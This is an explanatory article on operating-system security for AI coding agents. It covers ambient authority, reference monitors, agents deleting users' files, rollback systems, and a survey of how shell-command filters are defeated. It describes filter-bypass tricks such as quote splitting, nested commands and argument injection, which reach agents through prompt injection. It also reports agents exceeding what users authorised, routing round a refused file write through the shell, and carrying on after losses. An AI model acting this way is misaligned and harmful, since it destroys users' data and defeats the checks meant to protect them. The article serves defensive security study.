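# Operating-system security and language-model failures in agents with shell and file access

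## How an agent's command reaches the operating system

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. Coding agents, the most familiar kind, work on a programmer's own computer, where they read and edit files and run commands through the shell, the program that takes typed commands and starts other programs. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI work this way from a terminal window.

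An agent with shell and file access usually acts with all the permissions of the person who started it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." When such an agent does damage, weaknesses in both the operating system and the language model tend to contribute. Operating systems have long let programs hold more authority than they need, and their checks often cover one route to a file but miss another. Language models may follow hostile instructions in text, act on false assumptions about the machine, or do more than the user asked.

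A harmless request shows where each of these can enter. A programmer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts an agent and types "run the tests and fix what fails".

### From the sentence to a tool call

The model reaches the computer only through the harness, the program that turns the model's output into tool calls and returns the results. When the programmer presses Enter, the harness assembles a long text called the prompt and sends it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the prompt contains in Codex CLI: general instructions, a definition of each tool and its arguments, a description of the sandbox, the current folder, the name of the user's shell and, at the end, the user's sentence. The sandbox is the set of limits on files, network and system calls that the operating system enforces on a process and its children. Most items carry a role, such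 as "developer" or "user", which signals how much weight the model should give them. But all of it is text, so if the description of the sandbox is wrong, the model will plan around the wrong description.

The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". To test a JavaScript project, for example, the call would name the shell tool and give the command `npm test`, the folder to run it in and a time limit. At this point, nobody has checked the model's choice and the command has not run.

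### From the harness to the kernel

The harness now decides whether to act on the request. Anthropic explains that Claude Code first passes a call to hooks, which are scripts the user can attach, and then checks it against rules that forbid certain calls or require the user's approval. If no rule settles the matter, the harness either prompts the user or passes the call to a permission classifier, depending on the mode. A permission classifier is a model that decides whether another model's proposed action may run without the user's approval. Users can also list commands that don't need approval, and Anthropic gives `npm test` as an example.

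A rule that matches the text `npm test` doesn't check which programs the command will run. `npm test` starts whatever script the project's configuration file lists under "test", and that script may start many other programs that neither the user nor the harness has checked. An agent that has just edited the project may have edited the script too.

Once the call passes, the harness starts a shell and gives it the command. The shell checks very little. It splits the line into words, finds the `npm` program and starts it. On Unix systems, access control depends on the user and group id of each process, and a new process inherits these ids from the process that started it, according to the lecture slides in Purdue University's *Capability-Based Systems*. The harness runs under the programmer's account, so the shell does too, and so do `npm`, the test script and anything the test script starts.

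The test program must open files through the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which checks every access to files, processes and the network. The kernel compares the process's user account and the requested operation, such as reading or writing, with the owner and permissions recorded for the file at the given path, then either opens the file or returns an error. On a laptop with one user, the kernel nearly always allows access to anything that matters to that user, because the source code, the family photographs and the keys to the company's servers all belong to the same account.

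The test program prints any failures, the harness appends them to the prompt, and the model reads them and chooses its next step. In Anthropic's example of this request, the model then searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. The tests run through a shell, but the harness's file tool writes the edits without starting one, so the edits go through different checks. Bolin notes that the cycle of calls and results can continue for hundreds of tool calls. It ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another call.

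The model receives the programmer's instruction, but the kernel receives only the resulting request. If the agent deletes a folder called `build`, that request is the same whether the programmer asked for a clean rebuild, the model guessed that one might help, or the model followed an instruction in a comment in a downloaded file. The kernel also can't distinguish the agent's deletion from one that the programmer typed by hand.

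### Ambient authority and least privilege

Security researchers call this arrangement ambient authority, meaning that a program's permissions come from the account it runs under, whatever the task. The program names a file and an operation, and the account supplies the permission. Unix and Windows both work this way, and for most software it has been acceptable. A text editor could in principle delete every photograph on the disk, but nobody wrote code to make it do so. With an agent, nobody has written the code in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that there is no fixed program to analyse, because the agent in effect composes new ones as it goes.

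In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) name this default after ring 0, the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs. The name exaggerates a little, since the kernel still refuses the agent whatever it would refuse the user. They mean that the agent has no lower privilege level for material it has merely read, so the user's request, a web page and tool output can all lead to actions with the same authority.

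The textbook remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. For the test request, that might mean access to the project folder and the test runner but not the network. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why these permissions are hard to specify for an agent. The maker of a phone app can declare its permissions once because the app does a fixed set of jobs, but an agent's job depends on what the user asks. In their example, a user of GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and discuss faults, asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have access to nothing else on the site. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires no permission to write.

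A model could perhaps draft the new list from the new sentence, but it would already have read the issue page, where strangers may have written text that could influence the list. Clearing the model's context first would be secure, but the model would lose everything it had learned so far. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this problem unsolved, and suggest policy languages precise enough for someone to work out how each added rule changes what the agent can do overall.

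### Hardy's compiler

Programs with too much authority caused trouble long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory.

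The company also kept its billing records in SYSX. A user who knew the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy can't find a faulty piece of code. The lines that wrote the debugging output were correct when written and became wrong later, when somebody granted the licence. A check for the directory name would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a check for the billing file would have missed the other sensitive files. In Hardy's account, the problem is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and couldn't state which it was using for a given write. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning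 that someone who lacks an authority tricks it into using its own.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" which proves that whoever presents it may use a particular object. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a ticket for the debugging file instead of a name, and the compiler holds a separate ticket for the statistics file. A user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

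Unix programs can do something close to this. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file. The compiler can't reach a new file by guessing numbers, so it can write its debugging output only to the file the launcher opened.

### How the model fails

Prompt injection is the failure closest to Hardy's story. The model obeys text in a file, web page or tool result as if the user had written it. For example, an agent investigating a failing test opens the README of a downloaded package and finds an instruction for AI agents to send a copy of the project's private settings. The agent complies, using its own access to send settings that whoever wrote the README could not read.

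Li and colleagues call this the confused deputy "in the original sense", and the problem that capabilities were invented to solve. For an agent, capabilities seem to solve only half of it. In Hardy's compiler, the code that wrote statistics was separate from the code that wrote debugging output, so each could use its own capability. A model takes in the user's request and the README as one stretch of text and can mistake the source of an instruction. If it held a capability for the project folder and nothing else, no README could lead it to open the rest of the disk, but it could still misuse its access to the folder.

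Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds while working would not work either, because a tool's documentation is a set of instructions that the agent has to follow to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise one GitLab issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. They argue that this differs from an attack in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from.

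An agent can be wrong about the machine's state even when there is no attacker. Suppose it asks the harness to stop a test server it started in the background, and the harness replies that the task has stopped. Li and colleagues found that in Claude Code this reply could be wrong, with the process still running. If the model relies on the reply and starts a second server, it may spend the next twenty minutes on errors unrelated to the code.

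Overreach is an action beyond what the user authorised, again without any attacker. For example, a user asks an agent only to make failing tests pass. The tests fail because the local database holds old records, so the agent wipes the database and refills it. The tests then pass, but the user never agreed to lose the data.

A model may also try to work around a refusal. Li and colleagues saw the model in Gemini CLI write a file through the shell after the file tool refused to write it outside the workspace, the folder set aside for the agent's work. This may be partly because the agent loop returns a refusal to the model as text, just as it returns a failed test, and when a test fails, the user wants the model to find a way past the error.

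### Anderson's reference monitor

The kernel can work perfectly in all of these cases, because the account has the permissions that the agent uses. Any protection has to come from a further rule, whose reliability depends on the components that must work for it to hold. Security engineers call these components the trusted computing base. In older systems it consists of hardware, the kernel and similar components that behave the same way every time. If only an instruction in the prompt keeps an agent away from the family photographs, the model is also part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a monitor that correctly refuses access 99% of the time. An attacker will look for inputs that fall into the remaining 1%, and has search methods for finding them. The researchers think that building provable defences on such a base is "perhaps impossible".

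The standard test for an access check dates from 1972. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. His panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access to the machine and could write programs for it. Its proposal was a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device. The mechanism behind it had to meet three requirements:

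- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to that user's own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with this confinement suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. So the system did not always invoke the check. If the operating system itself was counted as the check, he wrote, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Today's general-purpose kernels are much larger and meet the size requirement loosely at best. But Li and colleagues point to seL4, a small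 kernel, as proof that a real one can meet it.

A check can meet all three requirements and still enforce the wrong rule. Anderson's main aim was to confine a program to what its user may do, and an agent that empties its user's home folder stays within that limit. A footnote in the study defines the permitted accesses more broadly, as depending on "user and/or program function", and program function is what matters for an agent.

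### Where a rule can sit

The easiest place to put a rule such as "write only inside the project folder" is the prompt, or a file such as CLAUDE.md. Claude Code adds the standing instructions in that file to the model's input in every session. The rule then works only as long as the model follows it. Anthropic explains that such instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. A rule that the user typed early in a long conversation may even disappear, because the harness replaces old text with a summary when space runs short. Li and colleagues conclude that a rule in the prompt meets none of Anderson's requirements. The model may not follow it, hostile text in the same prompt can override it, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with it.

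Developers can instead write the rule into the code of one tool. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file tools ask the user before they access a path outside the working directory. This is an improvement because the harness enforces the rule whether or not the model is willing to follow it. But the check runs only when the model calls that tool. A shell command can write to the same file without triggering the check, which is how the model in Gemini CLI got its file written. A University of Vermont guide warns Claude Code users that the file tools and the shell reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. The check fails Anderson's standard because the system does not always invoke it.

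Alternatively, the operating system can enforce the rule on the process. The harness starts the shell inside a sandbox, and the system then refuses writes outside the folder, whether they come from the shell, `npm` or a helper program that the test script started. The command's wording and the model's reason for choosing it make no difference. Slides on agent permissions from UT Austin say this kind of boundary holds "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". They distinguish it from approval, which determines only when the agent must stop and ask.

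Such a limit covers only the processes inside it. Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies to shell commands, while the file tools, hooks and any external tool servers run outside it. Bolin describes a similar division in Codex CLI, where the sandbox applies to the shell tool and external tool servers have to supply their own protection. A user who wants one boundary around everything has to run the harness inside a container or a virtual machine. Even then, the boundary checks only paths and operations, as the kernel's ordinary check does, so an agent with permission to write in the project folder can still delete every file in it.

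## Files deleted by mistake with the user's permissions

In February 2026, an agent with access to a family's desktop deleted fifteen years of their photographs. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, had asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office and household work, to organise his wife's computer. Anthropic advertises Cowork for this use, and in *Organize files across your desktop* it invites people to grant access "and walk away".

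### The photo folder

According to Davidov's post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, Cowork asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files and received it. Then, while renaming things, it deleted the folder that held every picture his wife had taken on her camera. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photos at over 15,000, and Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, reports 15,000 to 27,000 files.

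Nobody has published the commands. The closest thing to a record is a screenshot of Claude's explanation, quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. According to this explanation, Claude's script ran a delete command on "what it thought was a separate empty folder", using options that remove a folder with all its contents and skip confirmation. The folder was actually the existing `photos` directory. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, because the model generates it afterward like any other text, but this one fits Davidov's description. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records the case as an allegation and lists no response from Anthropic.

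It is not known why a full folder was mistaken for an empty one. The cause may have been a difference in capitalization. Macs normally treat `Photos` and `photos` as the same name, and according to a reply in *File Provider*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, most systems keep synced files on disks that ignore case. A script that created `Photos` for the sorted pictures and then removed `photos` as a leftover would delete the only copy. A script that wrongly assumed an earlier move had finished could do the same damage, and no account of the case shows which happened.

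The choice of command contributed to the deletion as much as the false belief that the folder was empty. Unix has a separate command, `rmdir`, that removes a folder only if it is empty. If the script had used it, the command would have returned an error and left the photos in place.

### Why the trash did not help

When someone drags a file to the trash on a Mac, the system moves it to a folder and keeps its contents. A delete command in the terminal instead removes the file's name from its directory. Once the file has no names left and no program has it open, the kernel marks its space as free.

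On a magnetic disk, a deleted file's contents remain until something overwrites them. Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's drive and then advised turning the computer off at once for this reason, according to *CRITICAL BUG*, the user's post on Google's forum. Less can be recovered from a solid-state drive, because the operating system sends the drive a list of free blocks, which the drive can then clear. Davidov ran recovery tools, but they found nothing.

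iCloud had already synced the new arrangement of files, deletion included. A sync service copies the present state of a folder to other places, whereas a backup keeps past states, and his wife had not set up Time Machine, Apple's backup program. Apple's support staff finally pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that retains removed files for 30 days, and he watched tens of thousands of them load.

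The photos survived because Apple held copies that the agent's delete command could not reach. In November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes when William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked it to renumber pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he recovered them through Dropbox's version history. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Code destroyed the database for a developer's websites. The developer, named Grigorev, also lost the snapshots he was counting on as backups, because the same administrative command covered both. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day.

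### A move that destroys files

The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025 involved a different kind of false assumption. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* recounts that Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out AI coding, asked the agent to move his files to another folder. He posted the outcome as anuraag2601 in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. According to Gemini's closing message, the command to create the new folder "likely failed silently", the model then misread its move commands as successful, and the files went to "an unknown location".

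A move command puts a file inside the destination if that is an existing folder, and renames the file if nothing exists under the destination name. A commenter in *Another AI fail*, a forum thread about the incident, objected that the reported deletion makes no sense, because moving something into a missing folder gives an error and deletes nothing. That is true of only some forms of the command.

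If an agent moves ten files, one at a time, to `archive` and no such folder exists, the first file is renamed `archive`. Each later file then replaces the one before it, unless the command asks before overwriting. After ten moves, only the last file remains, now named `archive`, even though all ten commands reported success. Something like this probably happened to Gupta's files, although Gemini's message isn't enough to confirm it.

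Listing the destination before the first move would have exposed the problem. Afterwards the agent apparently could not search outside the project directory, which it blamed on "security constraints". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six harnesses and finds that Gemini CLI's sandbox for shell commands is optional, so the shell can move files to places that the file tools are not allowed to open.

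Several other losses happened because a name referred to an unexpected location. In Unix shells, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home folder. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis that a Mac was wiped because a command meant for three project folders also listed the tilde. Docker describes a user whose agent had created a folder literally named with a tilde. When the agent later tried to remove that folder, the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the real home folder before running the delete command. Cross reports a September 2026 case in which Claude Code was told to change only a test copy of a project. A Windows directory junction, which makes one folder appear inside another, led from the copy to the originals, and about 48,000 files disappeared in 103 seconds.

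### Why every check passed

In one case, the kernel allowed an agent to delete photos because they belonged to the user's account. Docker describes another loss, reported by the developer Mike Wolak in October 2025, in which Claude Code started deleting from the root directory. It deleted every file Wolak owned, and the log recorded thousands of refusals for system folders.

Cowork had more protection than that. From the file paths in a session, the programmer Simon Willison inferred that Anthropic seems to mount the folder a user selects into a separate environment that cannot reach the rest of the disk. But changes to a mounted folder also change the original, because the agent has to be able to tidy the user's files. If the photos were in the folder Davidov granted, the boundary worked as designed and did not protect them.

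Davidov had also approved a deletion, but of Office files, not the files deleted by mistake. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the harness applied his approval only to the Office files or took it as general permission to delete. Wolak had also left approval prompts on. Zhong and colleagues point out that such prompts show a command but not what it will do to the files. Fatigue also leads people to approve the prompts without reading them.

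Defences against attackers, such as prompt-injection filters and virus scanners, look for hostile text or programs. These deletions involved neither, because the request came from the owner and the delete command is part of the operating system. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse by agents from February 2024 to March 2026. Prompt injection played a part in 21 of them, and in 130 the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted.

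These counts can't give the rate of such accidents, since people post about disasters and not about tasks that went well. They are more useful for showing what happens after a loss. In 68% of the cases where the report made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Of the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

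### Narrower access and older copies

Docker's solution is to run the agent in a small virtual machine that contains only the project folder, with read-only access to anything the agent should consult but not change. This would have saved the home folders, but not the photos if Davidov had given the agent access to the same desktop, because its task was to rearrange that desktop. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 42% of the harmful cases involved damage or leaks outside the project, so even perfectly confining the agent to the project would not have prevented most of the cases.

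Gupta could still lose files if the agent had permission to move them but not delete them, because moving a file can overwrite another. Overwriting was slightly more common in the study than deletion, at 44% against 39%.

If a rule can't prevent a mistaken deletion, the user may be able to restore the file from an older copy. Programmers already keep older copies in Git, which records versions of a project. Zhong and colleagues note that Git doesn't cover files outside the project, files the user has told it to ignore (often the sensitive or large ones), or work done since the last recorded version. An agent can also delete Git's history, because Git stores it in an ordinary folder inside the project.

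File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take snapshots of everything below a chosen folder. The user has to choose the folder in advance and move existing data onto a disk in the right format. A snapshot also mixes the agent's changes with everyone else's, so a user who restores an earlier snapshot loses whatever they have written since then. *EvoUndo* (2026) measured this problem on a harness's own settings and stored state instead of a disk. Its 300 tests required undoing one change while keeping a later, valid one, and restoring a full snapshot failed all 300.

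A copy-on-write layer leaves the original files unchanged. OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, places a writable layer over a read-only one. When a program edits a file, the system copies it to the upper layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes a file, the system adds a marker to the upper layer that hides the original. Discarding the upper layer undoes the whole session. However, renaming a file also copies its full contents, which makes this method poorly suited to an agent sorting thousands of photographs. A single layer also stores only the combined result of all changes, so the user can't undo one bad command and keep the sorting. Adding a new layer after every command would allow that, but each layer makes finding a file slower.

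### Undo built for agents

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux, to avoid this overhead. It stores changed contents in one flat collection and keeps a separate map from each path to its contents. YoloFS renames a file by changing the map, without copying anything. It also writes every change to a journal and marks the journal after each command, so the agent can see what the last command did to the files and undo it. The real files stay as they were until the user commits the changes, which the agent cannot do.

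Researchers tested Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. A code formatter, for instance, also deleted the documentation. On its own, Claude Code went ahead in ten projects and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it received a list of changed files after each command but no advice to look for damage. It noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects.

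In the other three cases, Claude accepted the changes as part of the job. One script copied the source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original, and Claude treated this as normal. The changes were still waiting for the user's approval, so nothing was lost yet. But a program following a script played the user in these tests, and a real person checking a reorganised desktop might have to spot one deleted folder among thousands of moves.

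Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file, to see whether the protection interfered with them.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

On a one-gigabyte test file, YoloFS stayed within about 2% of the speed of an ordinary Linux disk, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. YoloFS would not have run on the Mac that belonged to Davidov's wife.

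Databases offer a stricter form of undo called a transaction, which is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If Gupta's request had run as one transaction, the failure to create the folder could have cancelled the moves, but only if the harness had recognised the failure. A transaction would not have helped with the photos, because every command in that case may well have succeeded.

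If the harness rolls back the disk but the conversation still records that the files have moved, the model will plan its next step as if they were still in their new location. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a complete rollback must also clear the abandoned steps from the session history, any long-term memory, and the model server's cache of intermediate results from text it has already processed. In tests on seven families of open-weight models, rebuilding this cache removed every failure that the leftover results had caused.

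Recovery tools also often fail to cover the whole disk. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the files in an agent's workspace but not its empty folders or most file permissions. If the workspace is a Git project, the rewind does not undo any commits the agent made or restore any history it rewrote.

### Effects outside the machine

A rewind in *AgentRewind* does not reverse network requests or calls to outside services. A computer can restore its own disk because it controls every copy of the state being restored. Once an agent has sent an email, the recipient's mail server holds the message, and restoring a snapshot on the sender's laptop cannot remove it. Restoring the snapshot also leaves a payment in the bank's records and a leaked password known to whoever received it.

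*Planarian* (2026) handles remote changes with compensating actions. While the agent works, the system records an action that would reverse each remote change, such as deleting an entry the agent has just created. To roll back, it restores the local files from a snapshot and carries out the recorded actions. The paper reports that this lets users recover from an agent's errors with 3% overhead, and that undo and parallel attempts together improved task quality by 15 times in the best case.

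A compensating action is possible only if the outside service offers one, and it doesn't erase the original action. A refund returns the money, but the seller may already have shipped the goods. If the agent deletes a remote record, recreating it requires a copy of the old contents, and anyone who looked for it in the meantime will have found it missing.

The alternative to undoing an action is to delay it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which a harness held outgoing actions in a buffer until it had validated them, which reduced irreversible mistakes. Delay suits an email better than a database query, because the agent often needs the query's result before it can choose its next step. Even reading a secret is hard to undo, so YoloFS asks the user before a program opens a file in the home folder that no rule covers yet.

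There is little research on undoing agents' external effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works and reversal of effects such as payments and deletions in even fewer.

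## How hostile text becomes a shell command

Attackers were involved in only a few of the file losses that Zhong and colleagues collected. To harm a programmer through an agent, an attacker needs the model to propose a harmful command and the harness to run it without asking. Many harnesses try to prevent this with a command filter, which compares the text of each proposed command with a list. The list can be a denylist of commands that the harness should refuse or refer to the user, or an allowlist of commands that may run without approval.

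*GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, examined how eleven open-source agents control shell commands. It found ten of them open to attack, and the tricks that defeated the filters are decades old.

### What the filter checks and what the shell runs

Suppose a harness refuses any command that contains the word `hello`, and the model proposes this one:

`echo hel"lo"`

Suppose a filter blocks any command containing `hello`, and the agent submits `echo hel"lo"`. The program `echo` only prints the text that follows it. The filter searches the line for the letters of `hello` in a row. It finds no match because a quotation mark separates the two l's, so the harness passes the line to the shell. The shell treats quotation marks as syntax that controls where words begin and end. It splits the line at the space, removes the marks, joins the pieces and runs `echo` with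 the argument `hello`, so the blocked word appears on the screen.

Both programs worked correctly, since the string doesn't contain `hello` and the shell followed its published rules. The flaw is in the harness's design, which treats a check of the string as a check of the command that the shell builds from it.

People want the shell to rewrite commands. Quotation marks let a file name contain a space, and `$HOME` saves typing the full path of the home folder. The shell also runs commands nested inside other commands and inserts their output. There are countless ways to write the same command, so a longer denylist doesn't solve the problem. Adversa AI argues that thirty patterns fail as often as three. Some filters use a parser to split a line into separate commands, but they have the same flaw because they still compare their patterns with each command's original text, including the quotation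 marks.

### The survey of eleven agents

The research began with Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that used a denylist of thirty patterns. After getting past it, Adversa AI chose ten more agents by their popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as of May 2026. For each agent, the researchers read the source code to find any part that judged shell commands. They then wrote a small program that fed test commands straight into that part, without a model. The commands fell into five classes:

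- Quotation marks can split a forbidden word, as in the `echo` example. The shell treats program names the same way as any other word.
- Variables can stand for the spaces between words. A filter that looks for a program name followed by a space finds neither until the shell fills in the variable.
- A nested command can produce part of the outer command, so a program's name may not exist anywhere in the text until the shell runs the inner command.
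- Encoded text can hide a whole command. One program decodes it and hands the result to a second shell, and each step looks harmless on its own.
- Other programs can have the same effect as a forbidden one. Search tools, archive tools and disk utilities can all delete or overwrite files if they receive certain options.

In the last class, the filter checks the right text but has no rule for it, so a command can get through without any rewriting. The guard in opencode, for example, stopped a forced deletion but let an ordinary copy command overwrite a file without a confirmation prompt. A model could easily write that command by mistake, even without an attacker.

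When harmful commands passed the filter, the researchers ran the complete agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model. They planted hostile text in places such as a README, a build file or a reply from an external tool server, then checked whether the agent had changed a marker file.

| What controls shell commands | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns compared with the original text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | All five classes got past Hermes; 16 of 16 commands passed in opencode and 22 of 23 in Goose |
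| Patterns compared after splitting the command into words | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | 2 of 13 passed in Cline and 4 of 18 in Roo-Code |
| The user's approval, with no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Nothing stops a command once approval is off |
| A container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The host is safe until the user turns the container off |
| Splitting into words, plus four further checks | Continue | 0 of 21 could run without approval |

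The figure of ten out of eleven therefore combines different kinds of results. Only five of the ten had a filter to get past. Three relied on the user to approve commands and offered a setting that removes this step. OpenHands and SWE-agent run commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, but Adversa AI counts them as failures because both offer a local mode without one. Local mode is common on test servers and laptops, but the protection is missing there because the user switched it off, not because an attacker defeated it.

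The evidence against the five filters is stronger because it comes from the filters' own code, and the company published its test commands so that others could repeat the work. In Cline, 8 of the 13 commands passed when the user had set up only a denylist, and 2 passed when the user added an allowlist. Enterprise Security Tech reports a flaw with the same cause, CVE-2026-2256, in another agent framework, where content the agent processes could carry the hostile instructions.

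### What Continue did differently

Continue, a coding assistant that runs inside a programmer's editor, splits each command into words by the shell's rules before comparing it with anything. In the `echo` example, it would compare `hello`, without the quotation marks. It then asks the user about any command that contains a variable. If a command has another nested inside it, Continue judges the inner command by the same rules and treats the outer one at least as strictly. It also asks before sending the output of one program to a shell or other interpreter. Finally, it refuses any command on a list of destructive ones, whatever the user's settings allow.

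Continue's filter doesn't predict everything the shell will do, because some variable values and any decoded text become available only when the command runs. It is stronger than the other filters because it asks the user in these cases, whereas a pattern filter lets through anything it doesn't match.

Many harmless commands also contain variables. Continue asks before running one that mentions `$HOME`, or one that creates a folder named after the current month. Adversa AI estimates that a developer will confirm several such commands per session, and sees this as the reason people turn on automatic modes. Continue's terminal version has an automatic mode that runs commands without asking, even when its own checks call for the user's approval. The researchers gave it 24 harmful commands. With the default settings, it blocked or asked about all of them. In automatic mode, 18 ran or would have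 run, and it refused the other six because they were on its fixed list of blocked commands.

Most of the protection therefore came from users answering prompts, which they often approve without reading. The report calls Continue's design "sound" but lists two gaps in it, for commands nested inside quoted text and for the many programs that become destructive with certain options. Continue passed all 21 tests, so it handles the tested forms much better than its competitors, but this doesn't show that its filter is complete.

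### Approved programs that start other programs

The gap involving options had already caused trouble for allowlists. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes attacks on three popular agents, which the security firm does not name because it was still coordinating disclosure. RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on someone else's machine. Many of the agents the firm audits start approved programs directly, so no shell rewrites the command. The attacks worked through the arguments, the words that follow a program's name.

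Some command arguments are data, such as a word to search for, and others are options that change what the program does. Ordinary programming tools often have options that start a second program. A test runner may launch the tests through a helper, and a search tool may use a helper to convert each file before searching it. In one agent, the allowlist approved the test runner by name, and an option then made the runner start an unlisted program without any prompt to the user.

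The developers of another agent had blocked well-known options of this kind and required approval for new files. Trail of Bits found a version-control command with an option that wrote its output to a file, and a search tool with an option that could run that file. The agent treated both commands as safe and read-only. Checking each command more carefully might not have exposed the attack, because the harm came from combining them.

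The last agent gave its model a separate handler for each job instead of a general command tool. The search handler took a search term from the model, built the command itself, and put the term where the search program also accepted options. Command-line programs usually treat a word that starts with a dash as an option, so a search term starting with a dash changed what the program did. This fault is called argument injection.

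To block dangerous arguments one by one, a developer must know every option of every approved program and how the options work together. Public catalogues list hundreds of ordinary programs that can run code or alter files in unexpected ways. A new version of an approved program can also add an option after the developer has finished the blocklist. Blocking all options would avoid this, but a search tool is of little use without them. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem with file names.

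In Adversa AI's live tests, Cline and Roo-Code both deleted files even though they split commands into words correctly. This happened because the user had allowed a search tool and the model called it with its delete option.

### From a repository to the shell

An attacker can exploit a filter's mistakes only by getting a command to it. Someone who already controls the programmer's account can type the command themselves, without an agent. An outsider needs something on the machine to write the command for them, and can use prompt injection to make the model do it.

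The attack starts with an instruction placed where the agent will read it while working, such as in a README, a build file or the documentation of an external tool. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and writes the attacker's command as a tool call. The filter finds no match and lets the call through. The shell then turns it into the command the attacker intended, and the kernel allows it because it comes from the programmer's account. If the harness is in an automatic mode, no person sees the command.

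Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably refused when Adversa AI's researchers directly told it to run a destructive command. It wrote the same command when the text presented it as a routine build step or part of a tool's documentation. In a test of Cline, the model recognised one version of the text as hostile and ran only a harmless search. When the researchers made the instruction sound more official, the model ran a deletion. Adversa AI tested only this model, so the results show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on others.

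Prompt injection can do a great deal of damage even when the command filter is strong. An agent that obeys hostile text can insert a fault into the source code with its file tool, which bypasses the filter. It can also misuse any command the filter correctly allows. A good filter would block only the commands it recognises as dangerous and request approval for those it can't classify.

A weak command filter is less dangerous when the agent has read no hostile text. An accidental command to delete the wrong folder is unlikely to be disguised, so a denylist has a fair chance of catching it. But Adversa AI worries that such filters also make users confident enough to turn off approval, which is when an attacker can exploit the filters' gaps.

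Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to disguise anything. Researchers demonstrated such an attack in their laboratory with Plandex. In their scenario, a team has set up an agent to check each proposed change to its project automatically. A stranger proposes a change that includes a new build file. The agent opens the file to understand the project and decides to run `make test`, an ordinary command for running tests. The build file requires a cleaning step to run first, and that step deletes the team's cloud credentials.

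Plandex has no filter, but even a perfect one would have had only two ordinary words to check, because the harmful instruction is in a file that the program opens later, as with `npm test`. Adversa AI's study excludes software packages that are themselves malicious, since they run code whatever the agent's filter does, and this demonstration is close to that case. It is good evidence against automatic approval, but provides little evidence about whether Continue's filter is better than the others.

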